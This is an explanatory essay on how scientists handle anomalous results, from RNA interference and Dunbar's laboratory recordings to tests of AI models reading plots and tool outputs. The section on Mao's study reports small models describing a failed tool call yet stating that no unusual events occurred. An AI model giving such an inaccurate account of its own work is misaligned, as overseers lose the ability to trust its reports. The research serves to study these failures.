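# Anomaly handling in real laboratories and what it implies for AI systems

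## What an anomaly is and how laboratories have been observed

Anomaly handling is what investigators do when a result contradicts what they expected. Philosophers of science argued about it for much of the twentieth century, and in the 1990s psychologists began recording scientists at work to see how they handle anomalies in practice. The same question now arises for AI research agents, which are language models that plan, run experiments or analyses with tools, and draw conclusions over many steps. Each run leaves a trace, the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations, which an observer can study much as a psychologist studies a recorded laboratory meeting.

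A well-documented anomaly comes from genetics. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues tried to silence a gene called *par-1* in the nematode worm *C. elegans* by injecting antisense RNA, a strand complementary to the gene's messenger RNA. They expected the two strands to pair up, which would stop the cell from using the message. About half of the treated animals showed the lethal embryonic defect caused by losing *par-1*, as expected. As a control, they injected the sense strand, which has the same sequence as the messenger RNA and so cannot pair with it. Schneider (2025) recounts in *The controls that got out of control* that the control produced the same defect.

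An investigator in this position can dismiss the result as a fluke and carry on. The investigator can also blame the method, because RNA made in this way often contained some antisense strand, so the "sense" injection might have silenced the gene in the usual way. Or the investigator can change the assumptions and suppose that the worm mounts an active response to foreign RNA of either kind. Mello (2004), who later shared a Nobel Prize for the answer, describes contamination and an active response as the rival explanations for the result.

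Guo and Kemphues published the finding and admitted that they could not explain it. Researchers kept using the technique anyway. They later found that the silencing spread from tissue to tissue and passed through sperm and eggs for up to several generations. Andrew Fire proposed that the real trigger was double-stranded RNA, which forms when a preparation contains a little of both strands. When Fire's and Mello's groups tested the idea in 1998, purified single strands did very little. The double-stranded form was more than 100 times as effective by Schneider's account, and at least 10 and perhaps 100 times by Mello's. Anyone who had suspected contamination was partly right, but the contaminant acted through a mechanism that the accepted theory did not include, which biologists call RNA interference.

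### Anomalies, frames and artifacts

An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the investigator's current assumptions predict. Whether a result is an anomaly therefore depends on who is interpreting it and when. Silencing by a sense-strand preparation was baffling in 1995, but a biologist who knows about double-stranded contaminants would now expect it.

A frame is the set of assumptions that determines which explanations an investigator considers. A theory, a trusted method or the description of a task can be a frame. In the frame of antisense silencing, RNA acts only by pairing with the messenger RNA, so stray antisense strands were the obvious explanation for the failed control. Frame-breaking evidence is an anomaly that nobody can explain properly without giving up part of the frame. Reframing means changing the assumptions, or how the problem is represented, so that the anomaly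 becomes expected.

A theory's core assumptions are its central claims. In the worm experiment, the core assumption was that silencing works by passive pairing. Auxiliary assumptions are the supporting claims about instruments, materials and conditions that a test depends on, in this case that the sense preparation contained only sense RNA. Both assumptions turned out to be false, which is one reason the puzzle took three years to clear up.

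An artifact is a result that comes from the method or apparatus rather than the thing under study. In 2011 the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and the team later traced the effect to faulty equipment in the timing system. Whether something counts as an artifact can depend on the question. In 1998 Patricia Hunt's group, which studied chromosome errors in mutant mice, found misaligned chromosomes in 9–40% of egg cells from its normal control animals, up from 1.8% earlier. The cause was bisphenol A, a chemical that had leached from plastic cages and bottles damaged by an unsuitable detergent. The contamination ruined the comparison with the mutants, but similar errors appeared when the group deliberately put low concentrations of bisphenol A in the drinking water. The result that was an artifact in the mutant study was therefore also evidence that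 the chemical is toxic.

The worm and mouse stories are among five cases Schneider chose because a failed control led to a new finding. Schneider warns that most failed controls point to a flaw in the set-up.

### Outliers and misspecified models

Rarity alone does not make a result an anomaly in the sense used here. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics, draw the line with a formal definition. Take a model to be a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters, and let Θ be the set of all possible settings. If P* is the process that really generates the data, the model is misspecified when

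P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}.

No choice of parameters makes the model match the real process, which includes hidden variables and causes as well as observable results.

An outlier is a single data point that is improbable under the model. If outliers occur as often as the model predicts, they support it. For example, gravitational waves from merging black holes are rare, but detectors pick them up at rates consistent with theory. Events indicate that the model is misspecified when they occur at the wrong rate, have unexpected properties, or should not occur at all according to the model. The sense-strand control is an example of the last case, because the pairing theory implied that pure sense RNA would cause no silencing.

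An investigator first has to rule out chance. Particle physicists announce a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations from what the existing model predicts, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. This strict threshold guards against results like the excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider in 2015, which reached a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations and then disappeared as data accumulated. Ruling out chance does not identify the cause. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced a signal that it attributed to gravitational waves from the early universe, but physicists later attributed it to dust in our own galaxy.

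Cruz-Martinez and colleagues list four possible sources of an anomaly. The physical theory may be incomplete, a numerical approximation may be too coarse, the assumed statistical distribution may be wrong (such as when noise has heavier tails than the analyst supposed), or the instrument and the selection of data may introduce distortions. Only the first would normally involve a core assumption. The review adds that a model can pass every available test of fit and still describe the wrong mechanism, so an absence of anomalies is weak evidence that a frame is sound.

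### Why one contrary result does not refute a theory

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science active around 1900, gave the classic account of why anomalies are ambiguous. A hypothesis H yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ about the apparatus, the materials and the rest of accepted theory. If the prediction fails, it follows only that H or at least one of the assumptions is false.

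Duhem's example in *Physical Theory and Experiment* is Newton's theory of light, which treated light as a stream of tiny projectiles and implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse, which many took as the end of the projectile hypothesis. Duhem replied that the measurement refuted Newton's system as a whole, including its assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and that physicists could probably have built a different projectile optics to fit the result if they had cared to try. On this view, a physicist with a failing theory is like a doctor who must infer the source of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker who can take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

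According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem thought underdetermination was a serious problem only for physics, and W. V. O. Quine later argued that it extends beyond physics. The worm experiment supports the broader view.

Logic does not dictate how scientists must respond to a discrepancy, and Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that they mostly live with it. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) quotes his remark that "there are always some discrepancies" and that even stubborn ones usually yield to normal work in the end. The website Serious Science illustrates the point with Uranus, whose observed orbit departed from the one Newtonian physics predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and looked for another cause, which they found in 1846 when they discovered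 Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and astronomers expected a Newtonian solution there too, but it was Einstein's general relativity that accounted for the difference in 1915. Astronomers had treated the two anomalies in the same way, although the one in Uranus's orbit came from a false auxiliary assumption, that all the planets were known, and the one in Mercury's came from a fault in the core theory.

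Imre Lakatos built this pattern into a theory of scientific change. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he argued that scientists work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central laws and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that absorb contrary results. Every programme has unsolved anomalies from the start, so their presence cannot distinguish good science from bad. Lakatos instead judged a programme by whether its revisions lead to new and surprising predictions that come true. A programme degenerates when its defenders only adjust it after the event to fit known facts. He also held that there is no refutation without a better theory, and criticised Kuhn for making the change from one theory to another look like a religious conversion. Lakatos's test of new predictions is useful well beyond astronomy. Fire's double-stranded hypothesis accounted for the failed control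 and implied that purified single strands should do almost nothing, which an experiment could check. The test is harder to use in a laboratory that has to decide what to do next week, because Lakatos allowed that a programme may need decades to prove itself.

### Seven responses, and an eighth

Chinn and Brewer collected cases from the history of science, psychology and classrooms. They identified seven responses to anomalous data, which differ in whether the person accepts the data as valid, explains them, and changes the theory.

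| Response | Accepts the data? | Explains them? | Changes the theory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No | Palaeontologists at a meeting on mass extinctions never mentioned the iridium that Luis Alvarez had reported as evidence of a meteor impact |
| Rejecting | No | Yes, as error, chance or fraud | No | Astronomers put Galileo's first observations down to defects of the telescope |
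| Excluding | Need not decide | No | No | Theorists treated Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in fluid, as another field's problem |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | A student who disliked quantum mechanics wrote "I'll tell you in 20 years" |
| Reinterpreting | Yes | Yes | No | Critics of Alvarez proposed that the iridium had seeped down from limestone above |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Only in auxiliary claims | An opponent of Galileo conceded mountains on the moon but encased them in a smooth, transparent crystal sphere |
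| Theory change | Yes | Yes | In core claims | Leading defenders of phlogiston went over, one by one, to Lavoisier's oxygen theory |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the scheme in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. The results generally supported it but led them to add an eighth response, which is to profess uncertainty about whether the data are valid. They place this response after rejection. It differs from holding data in abeyance, where the person accepts the data and postpones only the explanation.

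Six of the original seven responses leave the core of the theory intact, but they are not necessarily mistakes. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. The figure is an impression, but the reasoning behind it is sound where most startling results are errors. The taxonomy does not show how common each response is, since its examples are there only to show that the response exists. The evidence about working scientists was also thin. In *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) noted that much of the research had used undergraduates and children, and named Kevin Dunbar's work as an exception.

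### From number puzzles to recorded meetings

The best-known experiment on undergraduates is the 2-4-6 task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The experimenter says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. The participant proposes other triples, hears whether each one fits, and announces the rule when sure. The rule is usually "increasing numbers". People tend to guess "even numbers going up by two" and then try triples such as 8, 10, 12, which fit both their guess and the true rule. A triple such as 1, 2, 3 would expose the error, but many people never try one. Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for this tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes, and some inferred that scientists have it too.

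In the 1997 chapter *How scientists think*, Dunbar questioned the inference. The rule in such a task is arbitrary, the participant has no relevant knowledge to draw on, and the link between hypothesis, test and result is far simpler than in a laboratory. The task also measures how people search for anomalies more than how they treat them, because a participant who tests only triples that fit a wrong guess may never get a contrary result. Feedback in the standard version is always correct, but Chinn and Brewer report that in a 1986 study of rule discovery, Michael Gorman told participants that results contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. The participants often threw those results out. Scientists work under that kind of doubt all the time, and they usually don't know how likely a result is to be wrong.

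Historical records are another source of evidence, but Trickett, Trafton and Schunn describe the results of historical case studies as mixed, with some famous scientists pursuing surprising results and others ignoring them. Scientists' memories are also unreliable. Dunbar asked one postdoctoral researcher how a discovery had come about, a week after the meeting where it happened and again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies that had led to the discovery, or that colleagues had supplied parts of the reasoning.

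Dunbar's remedy was to record and code scientists' reasoning while they did their own research. Dunbar called this *in vivo* research, in contrast to *in vitro* experiments with set tasks. After taking advice from scientists in the field, Dunbar approached six molecular biologists of international reputation at one major US university. All six agreed, and Dunbar chose four of their laboratories and spent a year in them. Dunbar used the first four months to get to know the people and their work, and found that new ideas arose in the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others question them. Because the scientists were already talking aloud to each other, Dunbar could record their thinking without asking them to explain it.

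Before each meeting, Dunbar interviewed the presenter about their hypotheses, what they thought the data meant and what they planned to do next. He taped the meeting, then interviewed the presenter again to see what had changed. He also used grant proposals and paper drafts for background. By the end of the year the material covered 19 research projects. The 1997 analyses drew on the four laboratory heads and 19 of their staff (12 postdoctoral researchers, five graduate students and two technicians).

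People with a background in molecular biology transcribed the tapes, and coders split the transcripts into statements, each roughly a clause or sentence, and classified them. To identify anomalies, two coders independently marked a finding as unexpected if the scientist had predicted a different result or expressed surprise at the finding. They marked it as expected if it matched the prediction, and as exploratory if the scientist had made no prediction.

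The sample is small and far from typical. All four laboratories belonged to one university and one field in the 1990s, and Dunbar chose their leaders for being unusually innovative. In one laboratory, all four projects under study led to significant published breakthroughs. The analysis of unexpected findings covers only four meetings of a single laboratory, with six experiments comprising 70 conditions. Dunbar and a graduate student, Lisa Baker, chose that laboratory because it had produced plenty of expected and unexpected results. Dunbar reports similar reasoning in biology laboratories at other universities and among doctors discussing patients, which is somewhat reassuring.

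Talk is also an incomplete record of thought. A presenter speaks in front of the head of the laboratory, and may have dropped an awkward result before the meeting or repeated the experiment until it gave the expected outcome. The coding rule requires a prior prediction or a show of surprise, so the coders would have missed a result that contradicted the theory if nobody in the room noticed.

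## How scientists and AI models notice that a result is odd

Noticing an anomaly requires an expectation, an observation, and the recognition that they conflict. Guo and Kemphues expected healthy embryos from their control injection, saw dying ones, and recognised the conflict. An investigator can miss an anomaly by having no expectation for the result to contradict, by never drawing the plot that would show it, or by looking straight at it without connecting it to what should be there.

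### Noticing during data analysis

Dunbar recorded meetings, where presenters had already chosen what to show. In *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data* (2001), Trickett, Trafton and colleagues adapted his method to scientists working at their own screens. They filmed two astronomers who spent about 53 minutes on new optical and radio data from a ring galaxy, and a physicist who spent 15 minutes on the output of a computer model of laser light striking a pellet. The physicist had built the model and believed it was correct, so he had firm expectations.

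Coders recorded a "noticing" the first time a scientist referred to a feature of the data, which could be as simple as a line or a colour on the screen. They then classified the feature as anomalous or expected. If the scientist made a remark such as "That's odd", the coders classified it as anomalous. Without such a remark, they used their own knowledge of the field, or checked whether the scientist had questioned the feature or compared it with one already classified.

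| | Astronomers | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Features noticed | 27 | 9 |
| Anomalous | 33% | 44% |
| Expected | 48% | 44% |
| Coders did not agree | 19% | 12% |
| Later references to each anomaly | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| Later references to each expected feature | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The table counts later references only within the same episode, meaning the stretch of talk before attention moved elsewhere. *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, a later chapter by Trickett, Schunn and Trafton on the same recordings, defines an episode as the time spent on one image. With that definition, the averages were 7.4 against 1.7 for the astronomers and 5.0 against 1.2 for the physicist, so the pattern does not depend on how the researchers divided up the talk. The chapter also reports that the astronomers noticed an anomaly about every six minutes, and the physicist about every four.

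The scientists discussed some anomalies at length. The astronomers found a large mass of hydrogen gas in which no stars seemed to be forming. They tried several images and hypotheses without success, and one of them suggested that they "gloss over it". But they returned to the gas several times, proposed four more hypotheses and considered collecting new data. They were still discussing it about 20 minutes after they first noticed it.

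These numbers come from three people. The significance test behind the comparison treats every noticed feature as an independent observation, which overstates the evidence. The coding rules may also exaggerate the difference, because questioning a feature counted as one sign that it was anomalous, and people tend to say more about things they question.

As in Dunbar's study, the count leaves out any anomaly that nobody mentioned. Of the features the astronomers noticed, 33% were anomalies, but this doesn't show what share of the anomalies in the galaxy data they noticed. They noticed nine, which would be all of them if the data contained nine but only a tenth if it contained 90. The data were new, so nobody knew the true number. To count misses, a researcher needs a planted anomaly, an unexpected result inserted on purpose.

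### Gorillas in scans and scatterplots

Inattentional blindness is the failure to see something unexpected but in plain view while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, viewers of a short film count the passes made by one of two basketball teams. About half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks into the middle of the game and pounds their chest.

*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether experts doing familiar work also miss things they aren't looking for. The researchers asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. In the last case they inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that many of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

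Other studies suggest that clinical relevance does little to keep an unexpected finding from being missed, even though a radiologist might reasonably filter out a gorilla because it has no bearing on a diagnosis. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024), Hults and colleagues reviewed five papers on radiology, some of which used clinically important findings such as a large breast mass. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists asked to rule out melanoma missed signs of iron toxicity. Hults and colleagues add that some misses may instead occur because finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find a second.

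For *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) invented step counts and body mass indices for 1,786 people so that plotting one against the other shows a waving gorilla. They asked one group of students to test three hypotheses, such as that women who walk more have a lower body mass index, and to report any other conclusions. A second group was free to draw any conclusions. In the group with hypotheses, 14 of 19 students missed the gorilla, compared with 5 of 14 in the other group. The odds of finding it were almost five times as high without a hypothesis (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034).

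The sample is too small to settle the matter. In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, on Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the counts and found the data about 5.9 times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery as if they make no difference. A reader who began with even odds would then be about 86% confident that hypotheses hinder discovery. The ratio falls to about 3 when the alternative allows an effect in either direction. They consider the claim plausible and would like to see a larger experiment.

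It is also unclear how the hypotheses affected the students. Students could test them without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher report that those with hypotheses very often skipped plotting. A student who skipped it never had the gorilla in view, whereas the radiologists missed a gorilla that was visible on the scan. Requiring analysts to always plot their data would help the students, but requiring radiologists to look at the scan would not help them, because they already did.

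Felin, Koenderink and colleagues raised a different objection in *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), doubting that finding an irrelevant gorilla resembles making a scientific discovery. Yanai and Lercher answered in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they had designed the study as a homage to the basketball film. The critics then argued in *Data bias* (2021) that data have no meaning until an observer brings a question to them. They are right that a result can be odd only to someone who expected something else. Yanai and Lercher had already accepted much of this in their original article, which says that recognising a pattern as surprising can take a deep understanding of the field. The expectation can come from broad knowledge of what normal data look like. The experiment is evidence only about the effect of a narrow hypothesis, which directs attention to a few summary numbers.

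### Language models reading charts

In February 2025 the blogger chi-raag gave the gorilla data to two language models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only the instructions for students without hypotheses (chi-raag, 2025, *Your AI can't see gorillas*). Those instructions include the assumption that both traits are normally distributed, which the gorilla plainly violates. Each model drew a scatterplot and reported averages, but neither mentioned a strange pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the distributions as approximately normal.

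chi-raag then uploaded an image of the plot and asked again. ChatGPT 4o replied that the points seemed to form an artistic pattern, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the data were probably artificial, but neither identified the gorilla. chi-raag's explanation is that the models wrote code to draw a chart without examining the result unless someone asked them to. If so, they failed in much the same way as the students who never made a plot. This was an informal test with one conversation per model, and both models are now long out of date.

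A chart can help a model that receives it as an image. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 on synthetic datasets. Both models described the data more accurately when a scatterplot accompanied the raw numbers. The researchers also tested a blank chart and a chart of different data to check that the chart's content was responsible for the improvement.

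Expectations can still override what a chart shows. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, November 2025) introduced a test called bluffbench, which secretly alters data on familiar relationships. One dataset gives the height and circumference of Douglas firs, which should rise together, but the altered plot shows a curve that turns back on itself. The leading models of the time often described the expected relationship instead of the one plotted.

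Couch and Altman's test appeared on the blog of Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software. According to Posit (2026), scores on it jumped in the spring of 2026, and by July the trick rarely worked. Posit also tried the reverse, asking models to transform the data and then secretly restoring the original relationship in the plot. The models reliably pointed out that the transformation did not seem to have worked. Posit had earlier tried to improve how models read plots. In one method, the model first wrote down what was visible, ignoring the axis labels and its knowledge of the subject. In another, a second copy of the model described the plot without access to the conversation. Posit found no general solution among these methods.

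The successor test, bluffbench2, came out in July 2026 and is much harder. A model works through an ordinary data analysis in the programming language R, and after a few turns the user asks for a plot, which contains a subtle flaw. The flaws are kinds that occur in real data, such as a stuck sensor, a faulty merge of two tables, mixed units, or missing values filled in along a fitted line. A model earns a full point for mentioning the flaw in its next reply, and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what the plot shows. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash shared the best score, 16%.

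A late mention earns half a point, so a score of 16% means that even the best models never mentioned the flaw in at least two-thirds of cases, even after a direct question. That supports Posit's view that the models do not see these flaws, rather than seeing them and failing to mention them. When the designers made a flaw slightly more pronounced, models tended to mention it consistently. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently passed an earlier version of one scatterplot in which the cluster of odd points was denser.

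When models added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, they seemed much less likely to notice the flaw. Like the students' hypotheses, the line may draw attention to a trend. This is only a correlation in the logs, though, because Posit did not assign the lines at random. Posit judges that the models lag behind human analysts, but it gives no human score. Newer models have come out since July, and scores on the first bluffbench rose quickly once they started improving.

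### Findings that a narrow task leaves out

Shin's study, from June 2026, asked whether a narrow task stops a model from reporting something that it would otherwise report. For a model m and a test item i, let R_open be 1 if the model reports a dangerous finding when asked for everything important, and 0 if it does not. Let R_task be the same measure under a narrower instruction. The gap is

IG(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i).

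Shin averaged the gap only over items where R_open = 1, so an omission counts only if the same model reported the same finding under the open instruction. This distinguishes omissions from a lack of ability.

The first experiment used 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem such as air trapped in the chest under pressure. When the prompt asked for all significant findings, four models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When it asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the rate fell to 8% for GPT-4o, 9% for GPT-4o-mini, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When it said to report only the nodule, the rate was zero for all four.

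Shin then ran 24 of the cases on larger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the dangerous finding in at most 9% of cases under either narrow instruction. GPT-5 never reported it, but many of its replies were empty, and only nine valid pairs remained for the comparison with the nodule work-up. Claude Opus 4.8, however, reported it in 83–96% of cases, and still did so in 96% when the prompt forbade mentioning other findings and warned that doing so would count as failure. Several of the other models were already old when Shin tested them in June 2026, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems.

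In a second experiment, closer to the original gorilla study, Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to chest images and asked models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never mentioned the star while counting. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 50% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. When the four models were told to describe everything, including anything artificial, their rates rose to between 79% and 96%. But that instruction also led GPT-4o to report an artificial object in 36% of images that had none. A fair score has to count both misses and false alarms, as signal detection methods do.

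These omissions may not be failures to notice. In the written cases, the models were given the dangerous finding in the prompt, and a model told to report only the nodule may simply be obeying. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following an instruction, to count passes. But those viewers said afterwards that they had not seen the gorilla, whereas Shin did not ask the models after the narrow task what else was there. The experiments therefore show that the models failed to report the finding, but not whether they failed to notice it, and a doctor who relies on the report is left uninformed in either case.

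How broad the question is seems to matter more than the amount of work. Adding a single question about the nodule to a general request cut the rate of reporting the dangerous finding from 100% to nearly zero. With three questions, the replies grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5's rate recovered to 88%, but the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Shin also gave GPT-4o-mini's narrow reports, along with the original case, to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical omission. Together, the two models reported the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. On 24 matched cases with nothing dangerous to find, the second model raised three false alerts.

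### Describing a discrepancy without calling it odd

A model can also report every detail of an anomaly and conclude that nothing is wrong. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, observed this in August 2026 with three small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model called a software tool repeatedly. After a long run of successes, most of them simulated, Mao made one call fail, for example by returning an invalid checksum (a code used to detect corrupted data). In the prompt, Mao forbade the models to compute the checksum themselves.

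Mao varied when the model had to explain what had happened, whether the system told it about the failure, and how rare failures were supposed to be. That produced 72 usable replies, 24 for each model. Mao read each one and sorted it into one of three groups:

- **Flagging** replies called the discrepancy unusual or unexpected.
- **Normalising** replies described it but called the result valid or consistent with normal behaviour.
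- **Mixed** replies did both.

The models differed most when they had to explain the failed call immediately without being told it had failed. Llama flagged the failure in two of its three replies, and the third was mixed. All three of Mistral's replies were mixed. Qwen normalised the failure in two replies, and the third was mixed. One Qwen reply included the sentence "No unusual events occurred", even though it described the same checksum problem that Llama had flagged. When the system announced the failure and asked for an immediate explanation, all three models flagged it every time.

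Announcing the failure did not help much when the explanation came later or covered a whole batch of calls. Under those schedules, Qwen normalised the failure in 17 of its 18 replies. The system had announced the failure in nine of the 18, so at least eight of the normalising replies came after an announcement. Mistral never flagged a failure outright under these schedules. Llama flagged one outright in four of six replies about a batch, but mostly hedged or normalised under the other schedules.

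Some of these comparisons have only three replies, so the exact proportions mean little, and models of this size are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The study is still useful because it separates describing a discrepancy from recognising it as an anomaly. A keyword search for "checksum" would have counted Qwen's replies as successes even when they treated the discrepancy as normal. Similarly, agents in longer research tasks sometimes write down contrary evidence and then do not use it.

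### Unexplained events at the Large Hadron Collider

Particle physicists already use AI to search for anomalies that nobody planted. *Searching for Anomalies with Foundation Models* (Mikuni and Nachman, 2026) applies OmniLearned, a foundation model, to public data that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider recorded in 2016. Foundation models are trained on a large body of data and then reused for many tasks. OmniLearned scores jets, the sprays of particles that come out of a collision. It gives high anomaly scores to jets that appear to contain two, three or four smaller sprays, a structure that ordinary jets usually lack.

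Mikuni and Nachman had earlier used small and medium versions of the model to rediscover the top quark, a known particle, as if it were an anomaly. When they repeated the exercise with the large version, a strange shape appeared at masses below the top-quark peak, where they had expected a smooth decline. In March 2026 they published a full analysis of about 1,000 collisions in which both jets had very high scores.

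To decide whether the shape was odd, they had to estimate how many ordinary collisions would pass the same selection. They divided collisions into four groups. In group A both jets pass the threshold, in B and C only one of them does, and in D neither does. If the two scores are independent for ordinary collisions, the expected number in group A is

N_A = N_B × N_C / N_D.

This method worked well on simulated collisions. In the real data, known processes accounted for the collisions selected using the small model's scores. The large model, which has about 250 times as many parameters but was trained on the same data, selected a different mix of collisions. Known processes did not fit these well, and an unexpected bump appeared at a mass of around 130 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, the unit physicists use for particle masses).

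Adding a component shaped like pairs of Higgs bosons improved the fit by 3.3 standard deviations, and by 4.25 after two further selections. Real Higgs pairs cannot explain the excess, because they would have to occur about 4,000 times as often as theory predicts, far beyond the limits other experiments have set. Mikuni and Nachman used them only as a stand-in for something with a similar shape, and they claim no discovery. They acknowledge that choosing selections during the analysis affects the true significance. A more flexible treatment of top quarks reduced the 4.25 to 3.47. When they selected collisions with a different tool, designed to find particles that decay into pairs of bottom quarks, the excess was only 0.99 standard deviations.

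OmniLearned ranked the collisions, but it was the physicists who expected a smooth curve and saw a bump. The second selection tool picked only 20–40% of the collisions that OmniLearned had chosen. This could mean that OmniLearned is sensitive to a structure the other tool misses, or that the bump is an artifact of how OmniLearned selects jets. Mikuni and Nachman released their code and data so that others could investigate.

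## When scientists blame the method and when they blame the theory

The bump at 130 GeV could come from an unknown process or from the way OmniLearned selects jets. Most anomalies present a similar choice. Error attribution means blaming an anomaly on the method rather than the theory. It is often correct, though it can also be a way to avoid bad news. The scientists Dunbar recorded usually tried this explanation first, and the published counts give a rough idea of how often they were right.

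### What became of 223 contrary results

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of the meetings recorded by Dunbar, a co-author, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The laboratories were small, with three or four postdoctoral researchers each, and they studied how genes control replication in bacteria, parasites and viruses. In one meeting, a researcher described two ways a four-base gap might be filled when HIV inserts itself into a host cell's DNA, either by one of the cell's enzymes or by the virus's own reverse transcriptase. Many other experiments tested new techniques rather than biological theories.

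The meetings covered 28 projects and 165 experiments, which produced 417 results. Coders marked each result as consistent or inconsistent with the scientists' prediction and classified how the scientists explained the inconsistent ones. An explanation was methodological if the scientists looked for a fault in the procedure, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and theoretical if they turned to an existing theoretical model or revised one.

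| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results inconsistent with the prediction | 223 | 53% of all 417 results |
| First explanation: method | 196 | 88% of inconsistent results |
| First explanation: theory | 27 | 12% of inconsistent results |
| Followed up in further experiments | 154 | 69% of inconsistent results |
| Replicated | 84 | 55% of those followed up |
| Explanation after replication: theory | 51 | 61% of those replicated |
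| Explanation after replication: method | 33 | 39% of those replicated |

The rise in theoretical explanations from 12% to 61% overstates how far the scientists changed their minds. The 12% is a share of all 223 inconsistent results, including many that disappeared on repetition, while the 61% is a share of only the 84 that came back. The scientists first gave a theoretical explanation for 27 results. Even if all 27 were among the 84 that came back, the share of those 84 explained by theory rose from at most 32% to 61%.

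Only 27 results started with a theoretical explanation, but the scientists later explained 51 by theory, so they must also have blamed the method at first for at least 24 of those 51. The true number could be as high as 51, because the published totals do not link each result's first explanation to its later one.

Blaming the method seems to have been right more often than not. Of the 154 results that the scientists followed up, 70 did not recur and 33 recurred but still looked like faults in the method, together making up 67%. If the later explanations were correct, the other 51 results mattered to the theory. The true number could be higher, because a real effect may fail to reappear when the repeat experiment goes wrong, or lower, because nobody independently checked the scientists' final explanations.

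The scientists never followed up the remaining 69 results. If a third of those also mattered to the theory, the laboratories missed 23 informative findings. Scientists presumably repeated the results that looked most promising, which would make the number missed smaller. But they may also have dropped results because they could not interpret them, and some of those could have been important.

Results from the same project are not independent, so a single bad reagent could account for several of the 223. The category of theoretical explanations is also broad, because consulting an existing model was enough to count as one. The 27 early theoretical explanations can therefore be consistent with Dunbar's statement, in a talk reported by Times Higher Education, that his group had never seen a scientist suddenly propose a theory from one unexpected finding.

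### Why the method is a good first suspect

Judging from interviews after the meetings, the scientists were cautious largely because they knew how often experiments go wrong. Baker and Dunbar (1996), in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, report that biologists commonly say at least as many experiments "don't work" as do. Materials become contaminated, cells die and equipment drifts out of calibration. The laboratories Baker and Dunbar studied often spent weeks or months getting a technique to work at all.

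Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why a high error rate makes this caution reasonable. Let W mean that the theory is wrong, R that it is right, and C that an experiment gives a contrary result. Then

P(W | C) / P(R | C) = [P(W) / P(R)] × [P(C | W) / P(C | R)].

After a result contradicts a theory, the odds that the theory is wrong equal the odds before the result multiplied by how many times more likely the result is if the theory is wrong than if it is right.

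Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, and suppose half of all experiments are faulty, in line with the biologists' rule of thumb. For simplicity, assume that a faulty experiment always gives a contrary result and a sound one does so only if the theory is wrong. A contrary result is then certain if the theory is wrong and has a 50% chance if it is right. One contrary result therefore doubles the odds that the theory is wrong, from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%.

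The probability that the experiment was faulty rises too, from 50% to 83%. (Contrary results occur 60% of the time under these assumptions, and 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83.) The two probabilities add up to more than 100% because both faults can be present at once, as in the worm experiment, where the RNA preparation was contaminated and the pairing theory was wrong.

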